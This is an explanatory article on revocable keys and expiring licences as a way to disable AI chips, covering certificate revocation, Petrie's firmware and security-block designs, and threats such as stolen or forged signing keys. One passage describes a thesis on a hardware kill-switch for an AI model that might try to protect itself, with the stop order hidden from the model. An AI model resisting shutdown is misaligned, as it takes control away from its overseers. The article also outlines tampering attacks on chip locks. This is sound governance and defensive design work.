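# Revocable cryptographic keys as an off-switch for AI chips

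## How chips hold keys, and how a key is withdrawn

In AI governance, a revocable key is a secret number or signed permission that an AI chip needs for some or all of its work, and that an outside authority can cancel after the chip has left the factory. AI chips are specialised processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that companies use to train and run large AI models. Researchers have proposed that manufacturers or governments use revocable keys to disable smuggled chips or to enforce limits on training powerful models.

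Chips are an attractive point of control because they are physical, which makes them much harder to copy and hide than data or algorithms. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, Ansari (2026) names three useful properties of computing power: training draws enough electricity to detect, states can restrict who buys the chips, and a regulator can count the operations the chips perform. Commercial chips already contain much of the machinery for holding and checking keys, but they mostly lack the part that would switch the chip off. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), found no widely deployed way to stop an unauthorised buyer from using an AI chip after export. Ansari still ranks enforcement built into the hardware among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms.

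### From the factory to the data centre

A signing key is a secret number that a computer uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot forge one. A public key alone doesn't identify its owner, so a certificate does this. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named device, person or site, usually with an end date. The certificate authority that issues it has its own signing key and often a certificate from a higher authority. To verify a certificate, the checker follows this chain upward until it reaches a root key it already trusts. Nvidia describes a chain for its networking switch trays that runs from a root authority through an intermediate one to an issuer at the factory, which certifies the device.

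To give each H100 an identity, Nvidia burns a unique private key into the chip's fuses at the factory and keeps the matching public key so that it can issue a certificate for it. The fuses are microscopic links that a manufacturer can blow but nobody can restore, so the pattern of blown and intact links stores the key permanently.

Caliptra, an open design for this part of a chip, describes the steps in more detail. The specification comes from CHIPS Alliance (2024), an industry consortium, with contributions from AMD, Microsoft and Nvidia. The factory fuses a scrambled 512-bit random secret into the chip instead of storing the private key. Each time the chip powers on, the hardware unscrambles the secret, derives the identity key from it and wipes the unscrambled copy. On the production line, the chip also outputs a certificate request, which the manufacturer's certificate authority signs.

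The manufacturer's signing key is far more valuable than any one chip's key because it can sign certificates for every chip the company makes. It is therefore kept in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them on request without revealing them. In a Caliptra factory, the production line sends its certificate requests to a networked HSM, which can serve many machines. The HSM protects the key from being copied but does less to prevent misuse. An attacker who gets between the chip and the HSM could submit their own request and receive a genuine certificate for a fake chip. CHIPS Alliance lists this among the threats that manufacturers should examine.

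The circuitry that handles the fused secret also secures the chip's start-up. Engineers call it the root of trust, the small part of a chip that the other security checks depend on. It holds keys, or fingerprints of keys, that are fixed at manufacture. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short number computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Caliptra's root of trust occupies about a quarter of a square millimetre. When the chip powers on, unchangeable code compares the fingerprint of the manufacturer's public keys with the one in the fuses. It then uses those keys to check the signature on the firmware, the chip's built-in software, and halts the boot if either check fails. The chip also records the firmware's fingerprint before any firmware runs.

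Suppose the chip is now in a data centre and a customer wants to run a confidential model on it. The customer cannot inspect the silicon, so they ask for an attestation, which is a signed report in which a chip proves its identity and what software it is running. Typically, the customer's software sends a random number, called a nonce, which the chip must include in the signed report so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. For the H100, the customer's software checks that the certificate leads back to Nvidia's certificate authority, that Nvidia has not revoked the certificate, and that the report shows a correctly configured chip. The software should send data only if all three checks pass.

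The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from an industry standards body, stresses that whoever verifies the attestation report must have some privilege to grant or withhold. If the verifier only logs failures where nobody looks, attestation has no effect on security. Revoking a chip's certificate likewise has no effect unless some machine refuses to deal with the chip because of it.

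### Four ways to withdraw trust

Revocation means declaring a key, certificate or licence invalid before its end date. The revoking authority is the company, state or group of states that can do this or refuse a renewal. Revoking a certificate does not change its signature, which still passes every arithmetical check, so the system checking it must receive separate notice of the revocation. A system that refuses to proceed whenever it cannot check a permission is said to fail closed, and one that carries on is said to fail open.

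The simplest way to revoke a key is to publish a list. The authority signs a file with the serial numbers of all revoked certificates, and every verifier has to fetch it. The chip does not need to receive anything. A verifier with last month's list will accept a certificate that the authority revoked yesterday, although a strict operator can reject any list that is past its renewal date. Lists suit data centres with no internet connection. Nvidia allows local checks for such sites and warns that their revocation data may be out of date.

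Caliptra chips can carry a second identity, tied to their current owner, but no general service reports the status of that identity's certificate. CHIPS Alliance advises owners either to keep a list of the certificates they accept or to revoke an authority higher up the certificate chain. The list fails closed, because a chip missing from it is refused. Revoking an authority withdraws trust from every chip it has certified.

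Instead of consulting a list, a verifier can check a certificate's status with a live query. It sends the certificate's serial number to a server run by the authority and receives a signed answer, so a revocation has to reach only the verifier that asks, when it asks. Nvidia's *API Documentation* gives the possible answers as "good", "revoked" and "unknown". Its sample reply, from September 2024, is valid for exactly one day, so a verifier that saves its answers could keep accepting a revoked chip for up to a day. The verifier's operator must also decide what happens when the server does not answer. If the verifier accepts the chip anyway (fails open), anyone who can block the network connection can keep a revoked chip in use. If it rejects the chip (fails closed), a breakdown at the authority's server shuts out every chip, including those that have not been revoked.

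If certificates or licences expire after a short time, the authority can withdraw one without sending a revocation notice, by declining to issue the next. The system therefore fails closed, because permission ends unless the authority renews it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, argues that an off-switch for chips has to work this way, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place, behind physical shielding and without an internet connection. A mechanism that stops a device unless permission keeps arriving is called a dead man's switch.

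Expiry has drawbacks. A permission with an end date needs a clock that the owner cannot turn back. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore lists a reliable real-time clock as a desirable feature of a guarantee processor, a proposed secure processor that is sealed in with an AI chip and checks the chip's activity against agreed rules. A licence that runs out after a set number of operations needs a trustworthy counter instead. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection to the authority, but a chip with a fresh licence can then keep running for days after the authority decides to stop it. Some certificates also effectively never expire. A Caliptra chip's factory certificate has an end date of 31 December 9999, and the manufacturer cannot renew it, so anyone who wants to withdraw that identity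 needs a list or a status query.

The fourth method is to blow a one-way fuse in the chip, which revokes one of the manufacturer's keys that the chip has trusted since the factory. Lists and queries usually apply to the chip's own certificate instead. A Caliptra chip recognises several alternative firmware-signing keys and has a revocation fuse for each. If someone steals the first key, the manufacturer signs new firmware with the second and the operator blows the fuse for the first. The start-up code then rejects anything signed with the stolen key. The supply of replacement keys is small. The fuse table from CHIPS Alliance gives four revocation bits to each of two signature schemes and 32 to a third. Operators can blow these fuses in the field unless the manufacturer has locked them, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*.

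With this method, the revocation must reach every chip individually. A chip that misses it keeps accepting the stolen key until the fuse is blown, after which the chip rejects the key permanently. Old firmware with known flaws poses a similar problem, since the manufacturer's signature on it remains valid. Caliptra handles this with a counter, also made of fuses. The chip rejects any firmware with a version number below the counter, even if its signature is valid, and an operator can raise the counter but never lower it.

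An owner who wants to keep the flawed firmware can decline the update. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes closing this gap with an expiry rule, under which a guarantee processor that went about three months without installing an update would block the chip.

### What a revoked key takes away

Revoking a key can restrict a chip's ability to compute, its connections to other chips, or its access to things that others control, such as encrypted models, updates and cloud services. Who enforces the revocation depends largely on which of these it restricts.

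Restricting computation requires the chip itself to enforce the restriction. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) outlines a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip that would block operation without current firmware and, where the rules require one, a current licence. The licence is a signed permission, limited by time or amount of computation, that the chip checks before it runs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that, on losing a licence, would slow down or lose one capability, such as fast memory transfers, rather than stop completely. It also cites a commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licences to unlock functions of a chip they already own. Licensing is harder to enforce for governance because the check happens inside a device that a possibly hostile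 owner can take to a laboratory. CNAS acknowledges that manufacturers do not usually design today's commercial security features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

Connections between chips matter because leading models are trained on many chips at once. O'Gara and colleagues put the typical number at over 100,000 H100s, which must exchange data continuously and at high speed. In one scheme they discuss, each chip verifies the cryptographic identity of other chips before communicating with them, and limits how many it connects to. A regulator can lower that limit. A chip that loses its connections can still run small jobs, so this is a milder sanction than disabling the chip completely.

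With the third target, the decision moves off the chip. Petrie and colleagues propose that a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, leave a chip only in encrypted form and that only approved chips can decrypt them. A developer or cloud company that asks for an attestation before it releases a decryption key can refuse a revoked chip, using a computer that the chip's owner does not control. Opening up the revoked chip gains its owner little, because the owner would need the identity key of another chip that has not been revoked. But the refusal covers only future requests, so the owner keeps any weights the chip has already decrypted, and the chip can still run other software.

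The target of revocation also limits which methods work. Revocation lists and status queries work when the verifier is independent of the chip being checked, as a cloud service is. A chip that must shut itself off receives revocation notices through its owner, who has good reason to block them, so proposals for this case rely on permissions that expire.

### Why designers want revocability

A government approves an export once, but the chip then works for years (Petrie's calculations assume five). During that time, according to the CNAS working paper, US officials have no reliable way to learn who holds the chip. The paper describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. If those chips had needed regular renewals, the authorities would have had another chance to refuse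 after the sale. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) applies the idea on a larger scale, presenting expiring licences as a "controllable pause button" for AI development that works even on hardware already in use.

Revocation would work only on chips built for it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) concedes that existing chips, some of which cannot produce an attestation, will keep running through a long transition, and argues that it is enough to govern new chips while the share of old ones shrinks. Developing and widely deploying the new chips could take most of a decade, and chips sold without the mechanism in the meantime would add to the number that no authority can switch off. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequately secure hardware, and Ansari, citing the same research, allows another four years for wide deployment.

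Rules can change faster than hardware. In October 2023 a US executive order required developers to report training runs above a certain amount of computation, and in January 2025 a new administration revoked it. A chip with that threshold fixed in its circuits would have kept enforcing it for most of its working life after the order was revoked. Rules can also fall behind the technology. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for models that pose systemic risk at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, while the computation used for leading models has, according to Ansari, doubled about every six months. CNAS therefore favours limits that the exporter can update over limits that bind a whole generation of chips. A licence that expires lets the authority set new terms at each renewal.

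A more technical reason, and perhaps the strongest, is that keys can be stolen. A thief with the key that signs licences could issue them without limit, as Petrie notes, and the off-switch would be worthless. Authorities can make the theft harder by keeping the key in hardware security modules, or by requiring a quorum of key holders, t out of n, to act together to produce a valid signature. Once the key has been stolen, neither measure helps, and the chips have to stop accepting it and start accepting another. CHIPS Alliance treats this kind of renewal as a basic design principle for the chip's own identity. The buyer of a new Caliptra chip can fuse in a fresh secret on arrival, and a thief who copied the factory secret beforehand cannot derive the resulting identity.

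Replaceable keys have drawbacks too. According to a draft from the IRTF, a research body associated with internet standards, outsiders can usually see a device's built-in list of trusted keys without harm, but any change to the list causes problems. Petrie's design avoids changes by wiring the public keys for licences permanently into the circuit. This prevents anyone from misconfiguring or swapping the keys, but it also prevents anyone from replacing them after a theft. The fallback is to give different batches of chips different keys, so that one theft exposes only one batch.

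Withdrawing a chip's permission to run, unlike destroying the chip, can be reversed if it was a mistake. The Trusted Computing Group warns that one bad attestation signal can lead to hardware worth millions being wrongly condemned. Petrie and colleagues include, as an option, a sealed enclosure that responds to tampering by blowing many fuses to destroy the chip, but they keep that mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Permission can be restored only if somebody can still sign a licence. Petrie points out that if an attacker deleted every copy of the licence-signing key, the chips would stop permanently, so the design calls for several encrypted backups in different places.

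All of these reasons depend on an authority that keeps its keys safe and uses them fairly. O'Gara and colleagues worry that regulators with too much power to restrict chips could hinder legitimate business or infringe personal freedoms, and CNAS points to the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with a back door through which officials could read private data. An authority that can cancel a stolen key can also cancel the key of an owner who has broken no rule, and anyone who steals the authority's own key gains the same power. Making keys impossible to cancel removes that danger, but a stolen key then keeps working for as long as the chips that accept it are in use.

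## Licences that expire: from firmware checks to circuits across the chip

The most detailed designs for switching off AI chips depend on licences that expire. Two think tanks published early versions in January 2024. CNAS described its security module, and the RAND Corporation described a scheme called offline licensing. In both, a manufacturer or regulator signs a licence for a particular chip, and the chip checks the signature with a public key it already holds, without a network connection. The owner has to contact the issuer only to renew the licence, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes that the new one could arrive on a physical storage device.

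CNAS compares its operating licence to the product keys that unlock commercial software. The module would also stop the chip if its firmware were out of date, which protects the licence check. If somebody finds a flaw in the check, the owner of an unlicensed chip has an incentive not to fix it, but the chip would stop working until the owner installed the repair.

CNAS's plan has three stages. First, firmware updates would add a simple licence to chips bound for places where smuggling is likely. The second stage is chips that show permanent marks of tampering, which would be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. The third is chips that resist tampering outright, which would make inspections less necessary. All three stages require a way to track who owns each chip.

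RAND's scheme slows an unlicensed chip instead of stopping it. Ansari reports that performance would fall to 1% of normal when the licence expires, so the smuggler's 2,400 chips in the earlier example would have done the work of 24. The RAND team also noticed that the H100 already counts its operations, memory accesses and network traffic, so a licence could cap those counts. Ansari considers this the cheapest option but the weakest against a hostile owner, because Nvidia built the counters for debugging and firmware can access them.

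RAND pointed to Intel On Demand, a pay-to-unlock scheme for server processors, as a commercial precedent. Intel is discontinuing the programme and archived its public code repository in November 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. The precedent is also a loose one, because a customer who declined to pay Intel still had a working processor and little reason to attack the lock, whereas the owner of a smuggled AI chip would have to break the lock to get any use from the chip.

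### A version for chips already in use

The CNAS and RAND reports surveyed many mechanisms but did not work out the engineering. James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (2024) aimed to specify the simplest form of offline licensing that a manufacturer could deliver within a year. Petrie is a former Intel firmware engineer who now leads compute security work at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *James Petrie*.

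The design needs three features: a check on the firmware's signature, protection against reinstalling old firmware, and memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner cannot easily rewrite. Nvidia's product brief suggests that the H100 has all three. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six.

Each licence is a small file containing one chip's identifier, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks of a processor. Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. At 1.5 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for a data-centre chip, the allowance lasts about eight days.

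When the chip starts, it checks for a licence that has the chip's identifier, a valid signature from the regulator and a number higher than any the chip has used before. If it finds one, it records the number, adds the licence's allowance to a meter and begins work. The meter counts down with each tick. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence. Any allowance left on the current licence is lost if the chip is switched off.

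Most of the attacks Petrie considers are attempts to get more use out of a licence than the regulator granted. To prevent reuse, the chip needs a permanent record of the licences it has used, and one-way fuses are the safest place for it. But a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits. If each licence uses one bit, 100 bits over a five-year life allow one licence every 18 days, and 20 bits allow one every three months. The regulator may therefore have to issue longer licences than it would like. Owners might also stockpile licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie's remedy is for the regulator to require an attestation that the chip has used its earlier licences before signing more.

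Chips already sold pose a harder problem, because the owner has to install the update. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty and of easy approval for future purchases. These incentives would work on a large cloud company. They wouldn't influence a smuggler who has no warranty and doesn't apply for export approval, so among smuggled chips the firmware version would mostly affect those that left the factory with it installed.

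The design also has one meter, one licence check and one halting mechanism, and an attacker with a laboratory has to defeat only one of the three. Petrie bet that the equipment would be expensive and the attack hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie's later design, from September 2025, spreads the check across the chip. It would use thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each acting as a dead man's switch for a part of the chip that ordinary work depends on.

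The owner of a smuggled chip can block a shutdown order by disconnecting the chip from the network and shielding it from outside signals. With a dead man's switch, the chip needs new licences to keep running, so the same precautions make it stop working when its current licence expires.

An undergraduate thesis at Princeton, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), shows how hard it can be to deliver such an order. Forzani designed a switch that waits for an order to stop an AI model that might be trying to protect itself. To get the order past the model, Forzani hid it in the meaning of ordinary-looking sentences, but statistical analysis could still pick out those sentences, which would let an adversary filter them.

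Petrie's protocol works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero, and the circuits under its control do not work.
2. Each block generates a nonce, in this design a 128-bit random number.
3. A controller on the chip collects the nonces, and the owner passes them to the authority.
4. If the authority approves, it signs a separate licence for each nonce and returns the licences through the owner.
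5. Each block checks that its licence matches its current nonce and that the signature fits the public key built into its circuit.
6. If both checks succeed, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
7. Every operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts its part of the chip until another valid licence arrives.

The nonce stops old licences from being reused, because they do not match the new number, and it requires no fuses. It also means that only the blocks have to be trustworthy. Even if the controller, the network and the owner's computers are all compromised, the worst they can do is drop a message, which leaves the chip without a licence.

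A block might control a simple junction that sends data left when the first digit of an address is 0 and right when it is 1. If the junction stops working, data goes to the wrong place and the results are wrong. Getting past one block gains an attacker very little, because they would have to get past nearly all of them without damaging the circuits alongside. Petrie makes this harder by placing the security transistors right next to the working ones. Petrie argues that this design reverses the usual situation in computer security, where defenders have to succeed every time and an attacker only once.

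Repeating the block across the chip makes attacks harder if they take separate effort on each block, such as rewiring circuits with an ion beam. The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret, non-state project with a billion dollars, trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. With 10,000 blocks per chip, unlocking 10,000 chips could take up to 100 million separate edits. Repetition doesn't help if the block's design contains a mistake, because every copy would contain it too, so Petrie recommends mixing several kinds of block on one chip.

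The random nonce also creates a problem that the firmware version avoids. A firmware licence identifies its chip, but a random number does not reveal which chip produced it, so an approved company could submit nonces from smuggled chips along with its own. The authority could ration licences by the number of chips the company has registered, so that each smuggled chip would use up a legitimate chip's share. It could also demand an attestation from the chip, although that would again depend on a single secret stored in one place. One of Petrie's variants solves the problem more cleanly by replacing the random number with the block's own identifier and a running count, so that a licence for one block is useless to any other.

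### The size of the blocks and the load on the authority

Petrie bases the block's estimated size on the circuit that checks signatures. He uses the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), a widely used scheme. Engineers have built circuits that check ECDSA signatures with about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

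Ansari thinks Petrie's figure of 40,000 is tight. Experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that defences against electrical attacks take up a lot of space. Still, if each block had to be four times as large, 10,000 of them would take up 2% of the chip, and a designer could use fewer.

The more serious question is whether the defences work. Ansari identifies two kinds of attack that a well-funded group could carry out with commercial tools. In the first, the attacker measures a circuit's power use to work out its secret key. This wouldn't help against Petrie's main design, because a block that only checks signatures has no secret key. In the second, the attacker briefly disturbs the supply voltage to make the circuit skip a check or miscount its allowance. That could work on a single block, but Petrie relies on the large number of blocks, and on varying the timing of their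 checks, to make it fail on the chip as a whole.

The authority also has to sign licences fast enough to supply every block. If a million chips each have 1,000 blocks, and every block needs two licences a day, the authority must sign two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. If the private key is to stay inside hardware security modules, those modules have to do all the signing.

In a footnote, Petrie multiplies the same figures over five years and gets 36 trillion licences, but the correct product is 3.65 trillion. A total of 36 trillion would require 10,000 blocks per chip, the number Petrie uses when estimating the area. The error is harmless here because Petrie uses the total to estimate the chance that a new nonce repeats one the authority has already licensed, which is roughly one in 10<sup>25</sup> with the larger total and one in 10<sup>26</sup> with the smaller.

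Adding blocks to frustrate attackers makes the scheme harder to run. With 10,000 blocks per chip, the authority would have to produce about 230,000 signatures a second, and each chip would have to send out 160 kilobytes of nonces for each round of licences instead of 16. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes, which fits the smaller number of blocks, and warns that even this could make operators of isolated data centres suspect that the chip is leaking information.

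### One day or thirty

*Resourced Authority* (2026), a model for governing AI agents, treats licensing as two processes that run at different speeds. People decide slowly and online whether to sign a licence, while the chip counts its use quickly and offline. The authority cannot control the chip between signatures, so it must accept its last decision until the licence expires.

A short licence makes revocation take effect quickly, but it gives honest users little time if the authority goes offline. The same remaining permission determines both how long a chip can keep running during an outage and how long it can keep running after the authority has decided to stop it.

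The table compares one-day and thirty-day licences, assuming that chips are always busy, renew only when a licence runs out, and have renewal times spread evenly. The signing load is calculated for a million chips with 1,000 blocks each.

| | One-day licence | Thirty-day licence |
|---|---|---|
| Longest a chip can run after the authority decides to stop it | 24 hours | 30 days |
| Average time it runs | 12 hours | 15 days |
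| Honest chips stopped by a six-hour outage | 25% | under 1% |
| Honest chips stopped by a one-day outage | all | 3% |
| Honest chips stopped by a one-week outage | all | 23% |
| Signatures the authority must produce | about 11,600 a second | about 390 a second |

A developer who renewed a thirty-day licence the day before the authority acted could still finish a large training run on it. If 100,000 H100s each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about 40% of their rated speed, they complete 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a day, roughly a third of the European Union's threshold for models that pose systemic risk. In thirty days they complete about 10<sup>26</sup>, ten times the threshold. One-day licences would stop the developer within a day, but if the authority's servers failed for a day, every hospital, bank and university on the same system would have to stop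 too.

Renewing early reduces the problem for honest users but doesn't remove it. If an operator always renews with at least ten days left on the licence, its chips can keep working through a ten-day outage, but they can also keep working for at least ten days after being revoked. The authority also has to limit how many licences it signs, because an owner who loads several in a row can run the chip for longer without another renewal.

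In Petrie's design, a power cut cancels even a thirty-day licence. The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip restarts, and the chip then generates new nonces that no stored licence will match. A data centre that lost power while the authority was offline could not use its chips again until the authority came back. The firmware version is less vulnerable because its chips can keep unused licences in memory and load one after a restart.

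Petrie does not settle on how long a licence should last. The signature calculation assumes two licences a day, while the advice on network failures suggests licences that last for days. Each firmware licence has its own allowance, so a regulator could vary the term by owner, giving a month to a cloud company it inspects and a day to a new buyer in a country known for smuggling.

An expired licence could also limit a chip instead of disabling it. RAND's 1% fallback would do this, and Petrie and colleagues suggest letting an unlicensed chip perform a basic set of safe actions. Either approach would reduce the harm from an outage and make a shorter licence term easier to accept. The authority would have to be sure that whatever unlicensed chips could still do was harmless, even across thousands of them.

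### Stolen keys, deleted keys and lost connections

Whoever holds the key that signs licences can decide who uses the chips, so *Resourced Authority* treats that key as the source of the power to govern. Petrie considers what happens if an attacker steals the key, destroys it, or cuts the connection between the chips and the authority.

Petrie's precautions against theft include hardware security modules and joint signing, but only separate keys for separate batches of chips limit the damage once a key has been stolen. The batches would have to be small, because Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. A stolen key should therefore unlock fewer than that, and a million chips would need at least 100 keys. Each key is part of the printed circuit, so each batch would need its own version of at least one mask, the stencil from which the factory prints the chip. That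 is likely to be expensive, which pushes manufacturers towards fewer keys and larger batches.

If an attacker destroys the key instead, the chips stop permanently once their allowances run out. Petrie recommends encrypted backups for this case, but they weaken the precautions against theft because each backup is another copy for a thief to look for.

If the connection fails, the chips stop only until someone restores it. Petrie proposes longer licences and a backup plan for carrying nonces and licences, such as by satellite link or on a storage device carried by hand. For a data centre with 100,000 chips and 1,000 blocks on each, the nonces would total 1.6 gigabytes, which fits easily on a memory stick. A courier could therefore keep a large site running, as long as the authority could still sign licences.

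These failures affect different people. A stolen key benefits owners whom the authority has tried to stop and leaves honest owners unaffected. Deleted keys and lost connections mostly hurt honest owners, because the other owners have already lost their licences. An attacker who wanted to cause economic damage could therefore try to destroy the signing key or block the authority's servers, and would not need to steal the key.

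### Hardwired keys and the weaknesses of December 2026

Petrie's choice of hardwired public keys depends on the signature scheme staying secure for as long as the chip is in use. That became harder to assume in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each, while testing unreleased AI models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. Cryptographers design post-quantum schemes to withstand quantum computers.

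The announcement does not specify whether ECDSA is among the affected algorithms or how severe the weaknesses are, so it leaves open whether Petrie's main block is still sound. But it does raise the question of what would happen if a chip's signature scheme turned out to be affected.

If the weakness were bad enough to let an attacker forge signatures, the attacker could write valid licences without the private key, and none of Petrie's precautions against theft would help. A hardware security module protects a secret that the attacker no longer needs. Requiring several parties to sign doesn't help if the attacker can forge all the signatures the chip accepts. Separate keys for separate batches fail as well, because all the batches use the same mathematics. The chips would keep running for honest and dishonest owners alike, and the authority could not repair them, since both the key and the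 circuit that checks it are permanent.

The firmware design would be easier to repair. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer could issue an update with a new key and a new algorithm. The separate signature that protects the firmware must still be secure, or the attacker could forge the update too. Owners must also install the update, and an owner with forged licences wouldn't want to. The module that CNAS proposed would give such owners a reason to, because it stops chips with outdated firmware from working.

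The official response to the discoveries also favours systems that can change. In an advisory quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the agency also urged them to build crypto-agility, the ability to change algorithms without replacing the whole system. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. If a chip with a hardwired scheme were sold in 2027 and lasted five years, Petrie's figure for a chip's life, it would still be using that scheme in 2032.

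Petrie foresaw this kind of failure, listing forged licences among the possible attacks and acknowledging that a state might know of secret weaknesses in common algorithms. As a defence, the paper proposes using different schemes in different blocks. Some would use ECDSA, others post-quantum signatures, and others no public keys at all. Because the chip cannot work without nearly all its blocks, an attacker would have to break every scheme. If 10,000 blocks were divided equally among four schemes and one scheme were broken, 7,500 blocks would still require genuine licences.

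One variant stores a 256-bit secret key in each block, shares a copy with the authority, and uses AES, the most common cipher for this kind of shared secret. The authority no longer has a single private key to protect, but it must guard a copy of every block's key, and the chip again contains secrets that attackers with a laboratory could try to extract.

Another variant uses no cryptography. The factory writes 10,000 random bits into each block and gives the authority a copy. To renew a licence, the block picks 50 positions at random and the authority must supply the bits there. Petrie allows for about 100 licences over five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 of the 10,000 bits. An eavesdropper who had recorded them all would know about half of any new answer and would have to guess the other 25 bits, which would take about 2<sup>25</sup> attempts, or about a year with a one-second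 delay after each. Because every licence reveals part of the secret, these blocks can renew only about once a month, and frequent restarts would use the secret up. A chip whose other schemes had all failed could therefore run for up to a month after the authority revoked it.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how an AI model helped researchers significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The model also found a better attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real cipher. Neither result affects systems in use, but a designer who had replaced every ECDSA block with a HAWK block would have exchanged one doubtful scheme for another. The HAWK result supports Petrie's advice to mix schemes, and suggests that at least some of the blocks should use algorithms that have survived years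 of attack.

However, a manufacturer that saves space by using only ECDSA blocks cannot add blocks for other schemes once the chip is made. Hardwiring a single scheme now looks like the hardest choice to defend in Petrie's design, and the mixed version should probably be the standard.

### How close the designs are to working

Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means working systems or prototypes exist. "Near-term" means only engineering work remains. "Requires R&D" covers ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" covers concepts with no clear path to being built. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

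| Mechanism | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Licences that build on existing commercial attestation | Near-term |
| Licences that withstand a state with physical access to the chip | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches embedded in the hardware | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowing or disabling of chips | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically |
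| Licensing of large training runs through legal reporting | Currently deployable |
| Licensing of training runs that the hardware enforces | Requires R&D |
| Several parties jointly approving a training run | Speculative |

The ratings fit the order in which CNAS and Petrie wanted to proceed. A firmware licence mostly requires engineering work, because it builds on security features already in the H100, while embedding thousands of blocks requires a new chip. The ratings also suggest that Petrie's one-year estimate covered only the easier work. Two years after the firmware paper, Ansari still found on-chip metering at the research stage and cited an earlier assessment that no functional prototypes existed.

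Ansari also questions whether a distributed design is the best one. Petrie's blocks avoid a single point of failure, but they are spread across the chip with no protective wall around them. A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure is easier to harden, but it is a single target, and all of the chip's traffic has to pass through it, which slows the chip by an amount nobody has yet published. For agreements between states, Ansari prefers the enclosure. Ansari also proposes a lower standard than Petrie's. Tampering should cost companies and criminal groups more than compliance, and if a state tampers with its own chips, the tampering should leave evidence that inspectors can find.

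Engineers have since begun to design some of the missing hardware. Forzani's switch exists as circuit code and worked correctly on two small graphics-processor designs. Its cryptographic part would take up less than a millionth of the area of a full-sized chip and needs about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly a millionth of a second, to check an order. Because it uses a stored secret key, its small size doesn't indicate how large a block that checks public-key signatures would be. Petrie and Peter Drotos have put an architecture for the security block in a public code repository, which *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) cites.

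Ma and Forzani studied how to limit a chip once it has lost permission to run. They looked for ways to slow it to varying degrees, because a complete shutdown also stops harmless work. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, they restricted the fast memory close to the processor. Cutting one resource to an eighth of its normal level slowed AI workloads by up to 80% and required negligible extra circuitry. RAND's fallback calls for a 99% cut. None of the four controls Ma and Forzani selected achieves that alone, although some combinations slow the chip more than their separate effects would suggest.

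## Cutting a chip off from clusters and models while it keeps running

An authority can also leave a chip running at full speed and block its access to other chips, encrypted models, updates and cloud services. The chip remains useful for small jobs but loses most of its value for building or running the most powerful models. Other equipment enforces the block, such as the neighbouring chips or a server that holds a model's key.

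### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

Three 2025 papers on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, present the most developed design for controlling which chips may work together. A FlexHEG device seals an AI chip, its memory and a guarantee processor in one enclosure. Petrie and colleagues place the guarantee processor between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can inspect, encrypt or block data passing in either direction. If sensors detect an intrusion, the device wipes its secret keys, so the chip can no longer prove its identity to others.

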